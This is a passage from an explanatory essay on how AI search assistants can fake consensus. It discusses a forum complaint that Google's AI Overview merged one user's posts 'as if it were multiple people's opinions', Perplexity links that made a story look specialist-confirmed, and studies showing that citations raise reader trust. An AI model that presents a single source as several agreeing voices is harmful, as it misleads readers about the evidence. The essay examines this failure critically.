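Documented examples of assistants presenting one person as several are hard to assess. In *The AI Overview isn’t a summary*, a mid-2026 thread on Google's forum for AI developers, a user complained that Google's AI Overview had merged posts they had written in separate threads "as if it were multiple people's opinions".

This is one unverified report from someone in a wider dispute with Google that includes complaints about data protection and copyright. The text of the complaint doesn't reproduce the overview alongside the original posts, so readers can't tell from it how the overview worded the supposed agreement.

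Forum software shows who wrote each post, but a retrieval system may pass on the text without the author's name. Two posts by one person in different threads would then look like two people with the same complaint. The developer could prevent this fairly easily by keeping the username with each passage, but that would not catch somebody who posts under two names or a blogger who retells another person's story.

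Later in the thread, the same user describes giving Google's search assistant a link to the discussion and asking for an analysis. The assistant cited the user's own post as a source. The user calls this a failure, but it is much weaker evidence of one, because the assistant had been given the link to analyse and nobody had told it who wrote the post. The answer would have invented a consensus only if it had presented the user and the poster as two people who agreed.

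The "Perspective" update described earlier is better documented, but it shows a different fault. The two links to agency blogs in Perplexity's answer could make a reader think that specialists had confirmed the story, even without the words "many specialists agree".

### What readers make of citations and agreement

The visible links matter because people seem to trust them before reading them. According to *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, Yifan Ding and colleagues found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) that participants reported more trust in a language model's answers when the answers came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. Participants who opened and examined the citations reported less trust.

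The effect of random citations is the more worrying result, because a random page gives a reader no reason to believe the answer. It also partly answers a question Wallat and colleagues raised in 2024, whether misleading citations increase trust as misleading explanations do. The result for people who opened the links is harder to interpret. If participants chose whether to look, those who did may have been more doubtful to begin with, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. The study also measured self-reported trust, which may differ from what people would do with the answer.

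Opening links should help most when the linked page is clearly about something else. It helps less with the Norvane, because the comment and the blog post both appear to confirm the answer, and the reader has to notice that they share one source.

People can miss this even when they have the documents in front of them. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil found that several articles making the same claim persuaded people about as much when they all relied on one source as when they relied on several. The participants read ordinary articles, not answers from a language model.

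Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes later qualified this result in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022). They found the illusion when it was unclear whether the original sources were independent. When they made the independence more obvious, people showed more of a preference for the claim with several sources behind it. This suggests that readers may assume different articles rest on different evidence unless something tells them otherwise, rather than simply counting articles. In an experiment described earlier, GPT-5.5 made a similar error with medical papers, and stopped when the prompt stated that two reports of one trial are not independent.

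If that explanation is right, an assistant could help readers by telling them which sources depend on one another. "Three blog posts repeat this comment" would tell readers of the Norvane answer something they couldn't tell from the links. "Many users report" replaces the individual reports with a conclusion about them, so readers can no longer notice a shared source.

Readers may not want a bare list of numbers, though. Crowdworkers for *ARQUSUMM* compared three forms of summary and gave the highest helpfulness score, 54.5, to the one that grouped reasons under each claim and gave the number of comments behind them. Ordinary prose scored 36.7, and a flat list of points with counts scored 8.8. The three forms differed in more than their numbers, so the scores don't show how much the counts contributed, but people seem to want the reason behind an opinion as well as the number who hold it.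 For the Norvane, that would mean keeping the house move in the sentence, since it may explain the only leak anyone reported.
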